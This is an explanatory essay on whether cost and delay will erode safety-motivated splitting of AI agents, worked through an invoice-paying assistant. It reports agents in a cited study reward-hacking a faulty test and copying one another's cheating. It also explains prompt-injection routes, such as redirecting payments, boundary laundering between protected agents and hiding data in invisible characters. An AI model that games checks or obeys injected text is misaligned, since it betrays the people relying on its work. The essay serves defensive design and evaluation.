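# Will cost and delay push AI agents that are split up for safety back into single agents?

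## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a search, a command or a payment, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task. Some developers divide an agent into parts that see different information and can take different actions, so that if one part is deceived or makes a mistake, it can do little harm. Dividing an agent makes it slower and more expensive to run, and single language models keep getting better at doing the work of several parts. Whether firms keep dividing their agents therefore depends on costs and incentives as much as on security.

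### An assistant that pays invoices

A small company that receives its bills by email might give an agent access to its accounts mailbox, supplier register and bank account. Every Monday, a clerk would tell the agent to pay the bills due that week.

The agent's model handles text as tokens, chunks about the size of a short word, and AI providers charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. On Monday morning the context holds the developer's standing instructions and the clerk's request. The model can open a mailbox only by writing a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software around the model runs the request and adds the result to the context. Developers call each action the model can request a tool. A permission is the right to use a given tool on given data, and the surrounding software enforces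 it. The agent searches the mailbox, which adds the invoices to its context. For each one, it looks up the supplier and calls the payment tool with an amount and an account number. The model has to process the whole context again at every step, which gets expensive by the fiftieth invoice. Prompt caching lowers the price and the delay by reusing the computation for text the model has already processed.

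This is a monolithic agent: one model with one context that reads everything, decides everything and holds every permission.

Now suppose that one email, disguised as an invoice, tells whoever processes it to send all of this week's payments to a new account. The stranger's instruction arrives in the same context as the clerk's, and the model may obey it. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text in a web page, email or file that an agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, traced the weakness in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) to the way trusted and untrusted text are joined in a single stream of tokens. He knew of no reliable way to make a model obey the trusted text while treating the untrusted text only as material to work on.

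Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took much the same view in December 2025. One of its staff explained in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* that a model only ever predicts the next token, so developers may never prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as they prevented SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. Giving an agent tools increases the possible harm, which NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* puts at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For the invoice assistant, that means emptying the account. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of hoping for a complete fix, and reconsidering whether to use a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

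### The same assistant in four parts

One way to reduce the impact is to take the assistant apart.

| Part | What it sees | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The clerk's request and a log of finished steps | Hand out work to the other parts |
| Reader | One email at a time | Fill in a form with five fields: supplier number, invoice number, amount, account number, due date |
| Payer | The completed form | Propose a payment |
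| Checker | The proposed payment and the supplier register | Approve the payment, block it, or refer it to the clerk |

The attacker's email now reaches only the reader. It may well mislead the reader, because splitting an agent doesn't make any single model harder to mislead. But the reader has no access to the bank and can pass on only five short fields. The worst it can do is enter a false amount or a false account number, and the checker compares the account number with the one on file. The checker can be another model, but a few lines of ordinary code are enough for this comparison. A forged bill that quotes a real supplier's real account for a slightly inflated sum would probably still get through, and an honest supplier that has just changed banks won't be paid until the clerk steps in.

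A boundary is an enforced limit on what one part may see, do or pass to another. Withholding bank credentials from the reader creates a boundary, but instructing it to leave the bank alone does not, because injected text can make a model ignore the instruction. Privilege separation, a practice from ordinary computer security, means giving each part only the permissions its job needs, so that the part exposed to danger has few. Safety-motivated decomposition, or separation for short, is slightly broader. It means dividing an agent into parts with different information or powers in order to limit harm.

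Splitting an agent into parts adds overhead, which is the extra tokens, money and time needed for the same task. Each of the four parts has its own instructions to read, every handoff (the passing of work or information from one part to another) takes time, and payments wait for the checker. Researchers who test such designs usually report two other numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and the task completion rate is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finishes correctly. The case of the honest supplier with the new bank account lowers the task completion rate.

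### Splitting for performance and splitting for safety

Developers also split agents for reasons unrelated to attackers. If four hundred invoices arrive at the end of the month, ten copies of the assistant can process forty each at the same time. Each copy also has a shorter context with less irrelevant text, which costs money to process and can cause mistakes.

Ten copies of an agent with the same permissions have no safety boundary between them. Every copy reads strangers' mail and can make payments, so an email that deceives one of them does the same damage as it would with a single agent. A developer can also create real boundaries with only one model, by running it in all four roles of the divided assistant with a separate context and set of permissions for each. You can therefore tell very little about a system's safety from the number of agents or models in it. It is more useful to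 look at what each part doesn't share with the others. In May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on agents. The summary in Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices* lists the components of each agent in a multi-agent system: its own model, inputs, tools, permissions, data sources, memory and outputs. A developer can separate the agents at any of these components, or have them share all of them. The announcement by CISA (2026), the American civilian cybersecurity agency, includes privilege escalation among the new risks, meaning that part of a system gains powers its owner didn't intend it to have.

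The two motives sometimes lead to the same design. Willison passes on a point from Google DeepMind researchers that pulling facts out of a document is easier than planning, so the part that handles untrusted text can be a smaller, faster and cheaper model. A company might then keep its reader separate only to save money, and still get the security benefit. But if the price of the larger model falls far enough, the saving disappears and the company loses its only reason to keep the reader separate.

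### Four forms of collapse

Here, "collapse" means the loss of a boundary, whether or not the number of agents falls. The invoice assistant can collapse in four ways.

- The developer merges roles into one context. A newer model reads the mail, plans and pays by itself, and the attacker's text is back in the same context as the power to pay.
- The parts remain but share permissions. Setting up separate credentials is tedious, so somebody gives all four parts the same key to the mailbox and the bank, and a deceived reader can now send money.
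- The check stays in the product but users switch it off. After the fortieth request for approval the clerk ticks the box that approves everything, or goes on clicking yes without looking.
- Messages between the parts become unreadable. The reader stops filling in five fields and passes on a block of numbers from inside the model, which is quicker and loses less detail, and which neither the clerk nor the checker can inspect.

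Only merging roles changes the number of agents, so a survey that counted agents would miss the other changes. The switched-off check may be the easiest to fall into, because no developer has to decide on it. Willison, following the DeepMind researchers, attributes it to user fatigue, in which people who face constant requests for approval start saying yes to everything. Expertise offers limited protection against inattention. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

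### Drexler's services and Branwen's agents

The disagreement about where economic pressure leads is older than language-model agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler (2019) argued against the then-common picture of advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. He reasoned that people want AI for services such as translation, engineering design or driving, and that no one service needs every ability. A pool of bounded services, including one that builds new services, could therefore do everything people wanted a general agent for.

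Drexler thought cost favoured dividing a system into components. Abilities that a task does not need are expensive to build and run, so developers who optimise for cost will strip them out. Separate components also let a developer test each one alone and have some components criticise what others propose. And they limit what can leak, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its messages. A reader that never held the bank password cannot give it away, even in an unreadable message. But the reader does hold the attacker's text, and an unreadable message could carry that text straight to the payer. Limits on information therefore still protect secrets when messages between components are unreadable, but they no longer protect the payer from manipulation.

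In the report, Drexler conceded that the degree of integration between components is "a matter of convenience", to weigh against benefits such as easier fault-finding. He expected competition to lead people to give AI control wherever speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading, but thought they could keep the slower strategic choices for themselves. He also conceded that somebody would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it.

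Three years earlier the essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, with later revisions), had argued that economic pressure runs the other way. A "tool AI" in this essay only gives answers, which people then check and carry out; an "agent AI" acts. Branwen's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about processes with several steps. If a share *f* of the total time goes to a step that never gets faster, then no improvement elsewhere can speed up the whole by more than 1/*f*. A human supervisor who accounts for half the delay in a trading system caps its speed at twice the present level. To put invented numbers on the invoice assistant, say that a payment takes 12 seconds, of which the check takes 3. Make everything else ten times faster and the payment takes 3.9 seconds, with the check now responsible for 77% of the wait instead of 25%. The check has not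 become any slower, but it has become the obvious thing to cut. (A checker that is itself a model will speed up too, so the argument applies most strongly to human approval.)

Branwen adds that supervisors lose their value as well as their speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, strong players at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 they were losing games through their own errors.

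Another argument is that an agent can do whatever a tool can do, and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act, provided it has learned when acting is unhelpful. The same reasoning suggests that a single agent should be able to match a divided one at any task, which is plausible as a claim about performance. The safety reason for dividing agents still holds, because a single agent that can do everything the reader, the payer and the checker can do can also do all of it for the attacker. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but holds that "the pressure will always be there".

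Branwen discusses whether people stay in charge of each action, and Drexler discusses whether advanced AI takes the form of one general agent. Neither is quite the question here. For example, an assistant could pay invoices with no human involved and still keep its four parts strictly apart. But their disagreement about cost is still relevant, since Drexler expected cost to favour narrow components and Branwen expected it to lead to the removal of whatever slows a system down.

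Events since then have partly supported each of them. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), an early response by a reader who had discussed the model with Drexler at length, called the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. The general-purpose language model was the biggest surprise. In a 2023 review of *Reframing Superintelligence*, four years after its publication, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems, but one model now translated, summarised and wrote code. He judged that this undercut his argument about the complexity of general agents "significantly (but not decisively)", and that the development of such agents now seemed likely. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023; CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services") adds that even specialised services now depend on the few firms that can afford to train the best general models.

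Drexler's more recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* is more confident and describes systems of many components as having become dominant. That may be right, but the essay cites as evidence a 2024 observation from Berkeley's AI researchers that such systems increasingly get the best results. This supports splitting agents for performance, but it is weak evidence that anyone maintains boundaries between the components. A firm that splits its agent only for better results has no reason to keep it split once a single model does as well.

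### The argument for collapse

The case that safety boundaries will disappear comes down to four premises.

1. Separation has a lasting overhead, which cheaper and faster models shrink but do not remove.
2. Better models remove the performance benefit of splitting, because one model can do the work of several parts as well or better.
3. Deployers, the organisations that put agents to work, bear the whole overhead but only part of the harm when an agent goes wrong.
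4. Nothing else, such as a law, an insurer, a customer's demand or a default setting, forces deployers to keep the boundaries.

Put together, they describe a simple comparison. Let *c* be the overhead per task, *b* the performance benefit of splitting, *H* the expected harm that the boundary prevents, *s* the share of that harm that would fall on the deployer, and *r* the cost that outsiders impose on a deployer who drops the boundary. A deployer who looks only at its own costs drops the boundary when

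*c* > *b* + *sH* + *r*.

Another set of invented figures for the invoice assistant shows how the premises depend on one another. Suppose separation costs 5 cents per invoice and prevents one $2,000 fraud in every 20,000 invoices, a benefit of 10 cents per invoice. A company that would bear the whole loss keeps the boundary. If its bank refunds three quarters of any fraud, the company's own share of the benefit falls to 2.5 cents. It still keeps the boundary if splitting also saves it, say, 3 cents by letting a cheaper model read the mail. Once a better model eliminates that saving, the company saves money by merging the parts, even though the boundary still prevents twice as much harm as it costs.

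The premises imply a pressure toward single agents. Its strength depends on these quantities, which differ greatly between an assistant that pays bills and one that drafts replies. A deployer may also misjudge *H*, particularly before its first serious loss. The comparison also assumes that only the deployer decides, but a clerk tired of approving payments can switch off the check without anyone at the company making that comparison.

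## How splitting an agent limits the damage it can do

The four-part invoice assistant keeps text from strangers away from any part that can make payments. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes this a general rule: once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title, assumes that anyone who gets text into a model's context controls everything the model writes afterwards, including its requests for tools.

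### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes the simplest general design that follows the rule, which is to run two models with ordinary software between them. The privileged model takes instructions from the user and can request tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The software, called the controller, runs the tools and stores all untrusted text in named variables, and the privileged model is given only the variables' names.

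With this design, the invoice assistant's Monday would go roughly as follows.

1. The clerk asks the assistant to pay the week's bills, and the controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model requests a mailbox search. The controller runs it, stores the first email as INVOICE-1, and tells the privileged model only that INVOICE-1 now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for the supplier, amount and account number in INVOICE-1. The controller hands the real email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as BILL-1.
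4. The privileged model requests a payment according to BILL-1. The controller fills in the real values and sends the payment.

An email with instructions to empty the account never reaches the model that can request payments. Willison allows one exception to the ban on passing text from the quarantined model to the privileged model. If the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", the controller can check that the answer is on the list and then show it to the privileged model. The five-field form in the four-part assistant extends this exception slightly, since ordinary software can also check that a date field contains a valid date.

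Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats its purpose. An attacker can also persuade users to copy and paste text across the boundary.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness in Willison's design, which he hadn't noticed. The quarantined model still supplies the values used in the plan. An attacker can't add a payment to the plan, but can mislead the quarantined model into writing a false account number into BILL-1. The privileged model never sees the number, so it carries out the steps the clerk wanted but sends the money to the attacker.

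### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues catalogue six designs, including Willison's. Applied to the invoice assistant, they would look something like this.

| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What a malicious email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the clerk's request into one of a few fixed commands and never sees the results | Nothing through the model, which reads no email |
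| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it opens the mailbox and can't add to the list later | Change the amount or account number in a planned payment |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and another part combines the answers | Get a wrong answer about itself |
| Dual model | The privileged model handles the contents of emails only by name | Change the values behind the names |
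| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools, and sends untrusted text to models without tools | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | A supplier asks when it will be paid, the model turns the question into a database lookup, and software deletes the question before the model writes its reply | This pattern guards against the person typing, not against email |

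In their map-reduce example, an agent has to find the files that contain this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers yes or no to whether it contains one of these invoices. At worst, a malicious file is marked as an invoice, and its author could have achieved the same by sending an actual invoice.

All six patterns work by making some tasks impossible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what useful work a restricted agent can do. One of their examples is an agent that answers questions from a company database. If the model never sees the query results, nobody can use the database to inject instructions into it, but the model also can't check whether the results answer the question and try a better query if they don't.

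Patterns that pass restricted answers across a boundary are only as secure as the restriction. For coding agents, the paper suggests that a quarantined model reduce untrusted documentation to a strict format, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison wonders whether that limit is safe, since an inventive attacker could fit a harmful suggestion into 30 characters. An attacker would have much less room in an account-number field, but much more in a free-text "remarks" field, which an accounts department is likely to request eventually.

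### CaMeL: a fixed plan and a record of origins

CaMeL, Google DeepMind's system, deals with the false account number. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), and the name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Before any part of the system reads the mailbox, a privileged model turns the clerk's request into a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. For the invoice assistant it might look like this:

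```
for email in search_mailbox("invoices due this week"):
    bill = quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", email)
    pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

A purpose-built interpreter then runs the program line by line. It tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and anything computed from a tagged value inherits the tags. The account number comes from a stranger's email, so it is still marked as untrusted when the program reaches the payment. The interpreter then applies the company's policy, which could allow payments to any account in the supplier register and refer all others to the clerk. That policy would do the same job as the checker in the four-part assistant, and would also miss inflated amounts. Companies have to write and maintain these policies themselves, and Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says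 he has trouble thinking them through.

Fixing the program in advance prevents untrusted text from adding steps to it, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity. But as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the text can still determine which of the program's steps run. For example, if the program pays urgent bills today and the rest on Friday, any supplier can get paid today by writing "urgent" on its bill.

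Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, into which testers can plant injections. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that CaMeL's median task used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent, but the medians in their table give only about 1.8 and 2.2 times. Their averages are higher, at 3.6 and 6.1 times, because a few tasks become very long. They also found CaMeL slower than their own defence.

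The true loss in task completion is probably larger than seven percentage points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues list a published completion rate of 54% for CaMeL with the older model GPT-4o, while they measured 83% for the same model without a defence. In *SecureClaw* (2026), a team developing a rival defence ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL finished only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. This result deserves less weight than the others because adapting someone else's system for a comparison can easily make it perform worse.

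Peters-Gill and colleagues used newer models on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, with several agents that each ran CaMeL. Completion fell by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. For example, if a supplier's email gives no amount and refers the reader to an online portal, a monolithic agent would open the portal, but CaMeL can do so only if the privileged model included that step when it wrote the program. A less noticeable failure occurred when one part couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued with the wrong figures. Stronger models seem better at anticipating such cases, so the drop in completion caused by separation may keep shrinking.

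### When protected agents hand work to each other

Protecting every agent with CaMeL may not protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a small system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database contained an injected instruction, which the database agent and the orchestrator handled as harmless data. The orchestrator then put the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the orchestrator as its user, so it trusted the whole request, based its plan on it, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

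The researchers call this boundary laundering and prove that it is hard to avoid. Their proof covers any hierarchy of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data and an agent can use the result of one call in its next call. In every such hierarchy, some user request will let untrusted data influence the system's plan, even if each agent is secure when used alone.

Their fix splits each handoff into two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planner never sees. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases per model and no policies switched on. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the split handoffs. Every attack that got past the separately protected agents used laundering.

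The results behind these averages varied widely by model. Without any defence, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, so separation did not measurably improve GPT-5.5's security on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not mean the model is immune, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, while people who adapted their attacks in a large public contest broke every leading model they tried. A deployer who looks only at benchmark scores could still conclude that separation no longer prevents any harm.

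### The OpenClaw experiment

CaMeL combines several protections, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Cheng and Tsao (2026), of the security company Trend Micro, tested two simpler protections separately in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*. They built an email assistant on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents with many tools, and attacked it with entries from a Microsoft contest in which the attacker tries to make an assistant send an unauthorised email.

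One design splits the assistant into a reader and an actor. The reader sees the raw emails, and its only tool stores a summary. The actor can send email but sees only the summary. A separate test used structured messages, in which the summary has fixed fields for the sender, the subject, the content and any actions to take.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded, out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
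| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
| Single agent with structured messages | 92 | 14.18% |
| Reader and actor, free-form summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Reader and actor with structured messages | 0 | 0% |

The first row shows 100% because Cheng and Tsao kept only attacks that worked on the single agent. They ran 22,899 distinct attacks that had succeeded in the contest against a single agent using the model gpt-5-mini, and kept the 649 (2.83%) that succeeded again. The other percentages are therefore shares of those 649. As shares of the full set, structured messages alone let through 0.40% and isolation alone 0.009%, if the discarded attacks would also have failed against those designs, which Cheng and Tsao didn't test.

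Choosing attacks this way also somewhat exaggerates the improvement over the single agent. Models can respond differently to the same text, so some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed on a second try even with no defence. The comparison between the two defences is more reliable, since both were tested on the same attacks, and 92 against 2 is a large difference. The difference between 2 and 0 means very little, because if attacks truly succeeded 0.31% of the time, a run of 649 would still produce no successes about one time in seven.

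Cheng and Tsao describe isolation as a hard constraint that holds however a model behaves. This is true of the reader, which has no way to send email, but less so for the whole system, because the actor can send email and reads text that the reader wrote. In the full design, injected content leaked into 63.7% of the summaries, and a filter that looked for it recorded what it found without blocking anything. The leaked content did no harm because the actor didn't act on it. Willison's pattern is stricter here, since his privileged model would never have seen the summary.

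The contest entrants wrote their attacks for a single agent, and Cheng and Tsao didn't test any designed to survive the summary. They also don't report the task completion rate or the delay. The experiment is good evidence that isolation protects better than formatting against existing attacks, but it doesn't show whether the divided assistant still completes its tasks.

### Separating the proposal of an action from its approval

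The designs so far try to stop an attacker from taking control of the part that acts. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a study from September, Jing (2026) assumes that the attacker has already succeeded, or that the agent has gone wrong by itself, and asks what can still stop the action. Separation of duties is an old accounting rule that nobody may both propose and approve the same sensitive transaction.

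Jing's system has four roles. In the invoice assistant, a planner would draft a payment. A policy gate, which is ordinary code rather than a model, would compare the draft with written rules and allow it, refuse it or ask a human. An executor would make the payment only with a valid approval, and an auditor would review the log afterwards. The agent can't modify the gate, the rules or the log. Each approval works once and covers only the exact data the executor is about to use, so an agent can't get a payment approved and then change the account number or send it twice.

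The tests involved commands and files on a single Windows computer. Jing wrote 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden operation from the gate, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate breakdowns of the system. The headline attack success rate covers the 117 disguised operations that could have run. Jing counts a request for human approval as a success for the attacker, on the pessimistic assumption that the agent can approve its own requests.

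With no controls, 98.3% of these attacks succeeded. A simple gate that inspected the text of commands reduced this to 43.6%, and the complete four-role design reduced it to 30.8%. Adding a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files a program can access, reduced it to 7.7%. A good part of the protection therefore came from the sandbox, a conventional security measure that doesn't involve language models.

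The version with the sandbox completed 48 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 88.9%. The first count was 79.6%, but Jing found that five of the eleven refusals were errors in the simulation of the sandbox. The other six occurred because the gate's list allowed work in folders that the sandbox's list closed. Fixing this mismatch presumably wouldn't require weakening either boundary. The 7.7% of attacks that took effect is also a simulated figure. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that tested it took effect, or 7.6%, but none were among the five the simulation had predicted. The overall rate therefore looks fairly reliable, but the simulation is a poor guide to which attacks get through.

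Jing also tested three models from different companies without a boundary, telling them to require approval before anything dangerous and then having them judge a sample of the cases. They let through between 90% and 100% of the disguised operations, with requests for approval again counted as permission. A gate made of ordinary code can also have defects. An early version checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get approval for one file and substitute another. Jing found four such defects, all by running attacks rather than by reviewing the design.

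### Wrong answers without wrong actions

None of these designs ensures that information taken from an email is true. Suppose the clerk asks which suppliers are owed money, and a supplier has planted text in an email that leads the quarantined model to list a debt that doesn't exist. The plan runs exactly as written and every tool call is permitted, but the clerk gets a false answer and may well act on it.

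Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar case with an email assistant. A plan fixed in advance prevents a malicious message from triggering new emails, but the message can still influence what the planned email contains, including private information hidden in invisible characters. The dual-model pattern has the same weakness, because the quarantined model writes the draft and the privileged model sends it without reading it. Requiring a user to approve each email wouldn't catch the hidden information, even if the user is alert.

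CaMeL's policies cover part of this gap. They can stop private data from reaching someone who has no right to it, because the tags stay attached to the data. But they can't detect an inaccurate summary, so separation prevents a smaller share of the possible harm for an assistant that mostly answers questions than for one that moves money.

### Parts that make the same mistakes

When the checker is a model, a second limit appears. Suppose that the reader and the checker each miss 5% of malicious emails. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same email 0.25% of the time, or once in 400. If both run on the same model, their mistakes may go together. For two parts that each miss a share *p*, with a correlation *ρ* between their mistakes, the share that both miss is

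*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 5% and *ρ* at 0.5, that comes to 2.6%, about ten times the rate for uncorrelated mistakes. With perfect correlation it is 5%, and the checker adds overhead without catching any mistakes.

Neither Cheng and Tsao nor Jing aimed to measure this correlation, but both report relevant results. In the OpenClaw experiment, the reader and the actor both ran on gpt-5-mini, and all 649 attacks were known to fool that model. The actor still obeyed only two of them, even with free-form summaries. Text that fools a model apparently seldom does so after another copy of the model has summarised it. An attacker who knew about the summary might succeed more often.

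Jing's tests of three models suggest that choosing a different company's model for the checker may not help much. Of 59 disguised operations, the models let through 53, 56 and 59, so at least 50 got past all three. Some of those were requests for approval, which an attentive human could have refused, so the real overlap may be smaller. The models did fail in different ways, since one treated a bare "please execute this" as authorisation, while the other two sometimes demanded confirmation for harmless work. Jing proposes, but hasn't tested, combining code with models, because a model might detect disguises that written rules miss, and persuasive phrasing has no effect on written rules.

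### Agents that copy one another

Parts can also pick up bad behaviour from each other without an attacker. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, where reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

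Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, labelled accepted or rejected. In these teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, before the record held anything to copy, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

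The most worrying result for the design of checkers is that some agents copy cheating even when a reviewer has rejected it. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them, about a third, cheated anyway. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

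In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates are little guide to how often such cheating would start in ordinary use.

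The teammates in Vaid's study all had the same job and read the same record, so there was no boundary between them in the sense used here. A divided assistant can recreate this problem through its logs. If the planner reads a log that includes blocked payments, it sees which tricks failed and perhaps a hint of how to get the next payment through. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop the copying.

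A separate context seems to help. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. An invoice assistant that opened a new context for every email would get much the same protection, but would have to reread its instructions each time.

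## What separation costs in tokens, seconds and failed tasks

An assistant that rereads its instructions for every email uses extra tokens to stay safe. Splitting planning, reading and checking into separate jobs also adds model calls. Every handoff uses tokens at least twice, when one part writes the message and when the next part reads it. Most of the added calls can't start until an earlier one has finished, so they add delay. A boundary can also block something the user wanted, and then the task fails or a person has to complete it.

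These costs don't always rise together. In one set of tests, an agent split into parts used fewer tokens than a single agent but took more than three times as long.

### The delay on one invoice

Suppose a supplier is on the phone and the clerk asks the assistant to pay one invoice immediately. The monolithic assistant makes six model calls, one after another, to find the email, open the invoice, open the delivery note, look up the supplier, make the payment and report back. If each call takes 4 seconds, the clerk waits 24 seconds.

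The divided assistant still makes those six calls. Before them, a planner spends 6 seconds writing a plan. An isolated reader takes 3 seconds over each of the three documents, and a half-second check follows each of the six steps. The total is

6 × 4 + 6 + 3 × 3 + 6 × 0.5 = 42 seconds.

If three copies of the reader work at the same time, the wait falls to 36 seconds. This is possible only if the planner can list the documents it needs at the start. If the assistant has to read the invoice to find out which delivery note belongs to it, the reads have to run in order. The remaining steps have to run in order either way, because the payer needs the amount before it can propose a payment, and the checker needs that proposal before it can check the payment.

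The figures are invented, but a check can realistically take less time than a plan. In measurements from July 2025, *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that calls tend to take longer when the model writes more tokens. A checker may need to write only one word, but it loses this advantage if it reasons before answering. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of commercial AI services, puts the extra wait for a reasoning model's first visible word at tens of seconds. Six such checks would add at least a minute instead of 3 seconds.

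The extra 18 seconds matter more when someone is waiting. A clerk with a supplier on the phone will notice them. On an ordinary Monday, separation would lengthen a run of fifty invoices from 20 minutes to 35, but the clerk can do something else in the meantime, and several copies of the assistant can share the work.

### How splitting can save tokens

Suppose an agent has *b* tokens of fixed instructions and adds *k* tokens to its context at each step. Since it rereads the whole context each time, it reads *b* tokens at the first step, *b* + *k* at the second, and so on. Over *n* steps it reads

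*nb* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2.

The number of tokens an agent rereads from its own history grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With 40 steps, 5,000 tokens of instructions and 1,000 new tokens per step, a single agent reads 980,000 tokens, of which 780,000 are history. Four agents that each handle ten of the steps, with 5,000 tokens of instructions per agent, read 95,000 tokens each, or 380,000 in total.

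Handoffs use up some of this saving. If each agent passes a summary to the next agent, which rereads it at each of its ten steps, the three handoffs add 30 tokens for every token in the summary. A 2,000-token summary adds 60,000 tokens, and a 20,000-token summary cancels the whole saving. If each agent passes on the complete history instead, the four agents together read the same 980,000 tokens as the single agent.

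Splitting saves much less on short tasks. By the same formula, the six-call invoice job uses 45,000 input tokens. The divided version makes ten more calls, and if each reads 5,000 tokens of instructions, they add 50,000 tokens and more than double the total. If the checker is ordinary code, only the planner and the readers add model calls, and the increase falls to 20,000 tokens.

The calculation also assumes that developers can cut the task into stages that need little information from one another, but safety boundaries don't always fall between such stages. An agent that reads each email in a fresh context gets the saving automatically, because old emails never accumulate. But if a checker needs the whole history to judge a payment, there is no saving, and the history has to be read a second time.

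### What prompt caching changes

Most of the 40-step agent's 980,000 tokens are text it has already processed, and prompt caching makes that text much cheaper to read again. Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens for ordinary input to Claude Opus 5.5, $5 for input that it also stores in the cache, and $0.20 for input that it reads back from the cache (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*).

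| | One agent, 40 steps | Four agents, 10 steps each |
|---|---|---|
| New text | 44,000 tokens | 56,000 tokens |
| Text read again | 936,000 tokens | 324,000 tokens |
| Input cost without caching | $3.92 | $1.52 |
| Input cost with caching | $0.41 | $0.34 |

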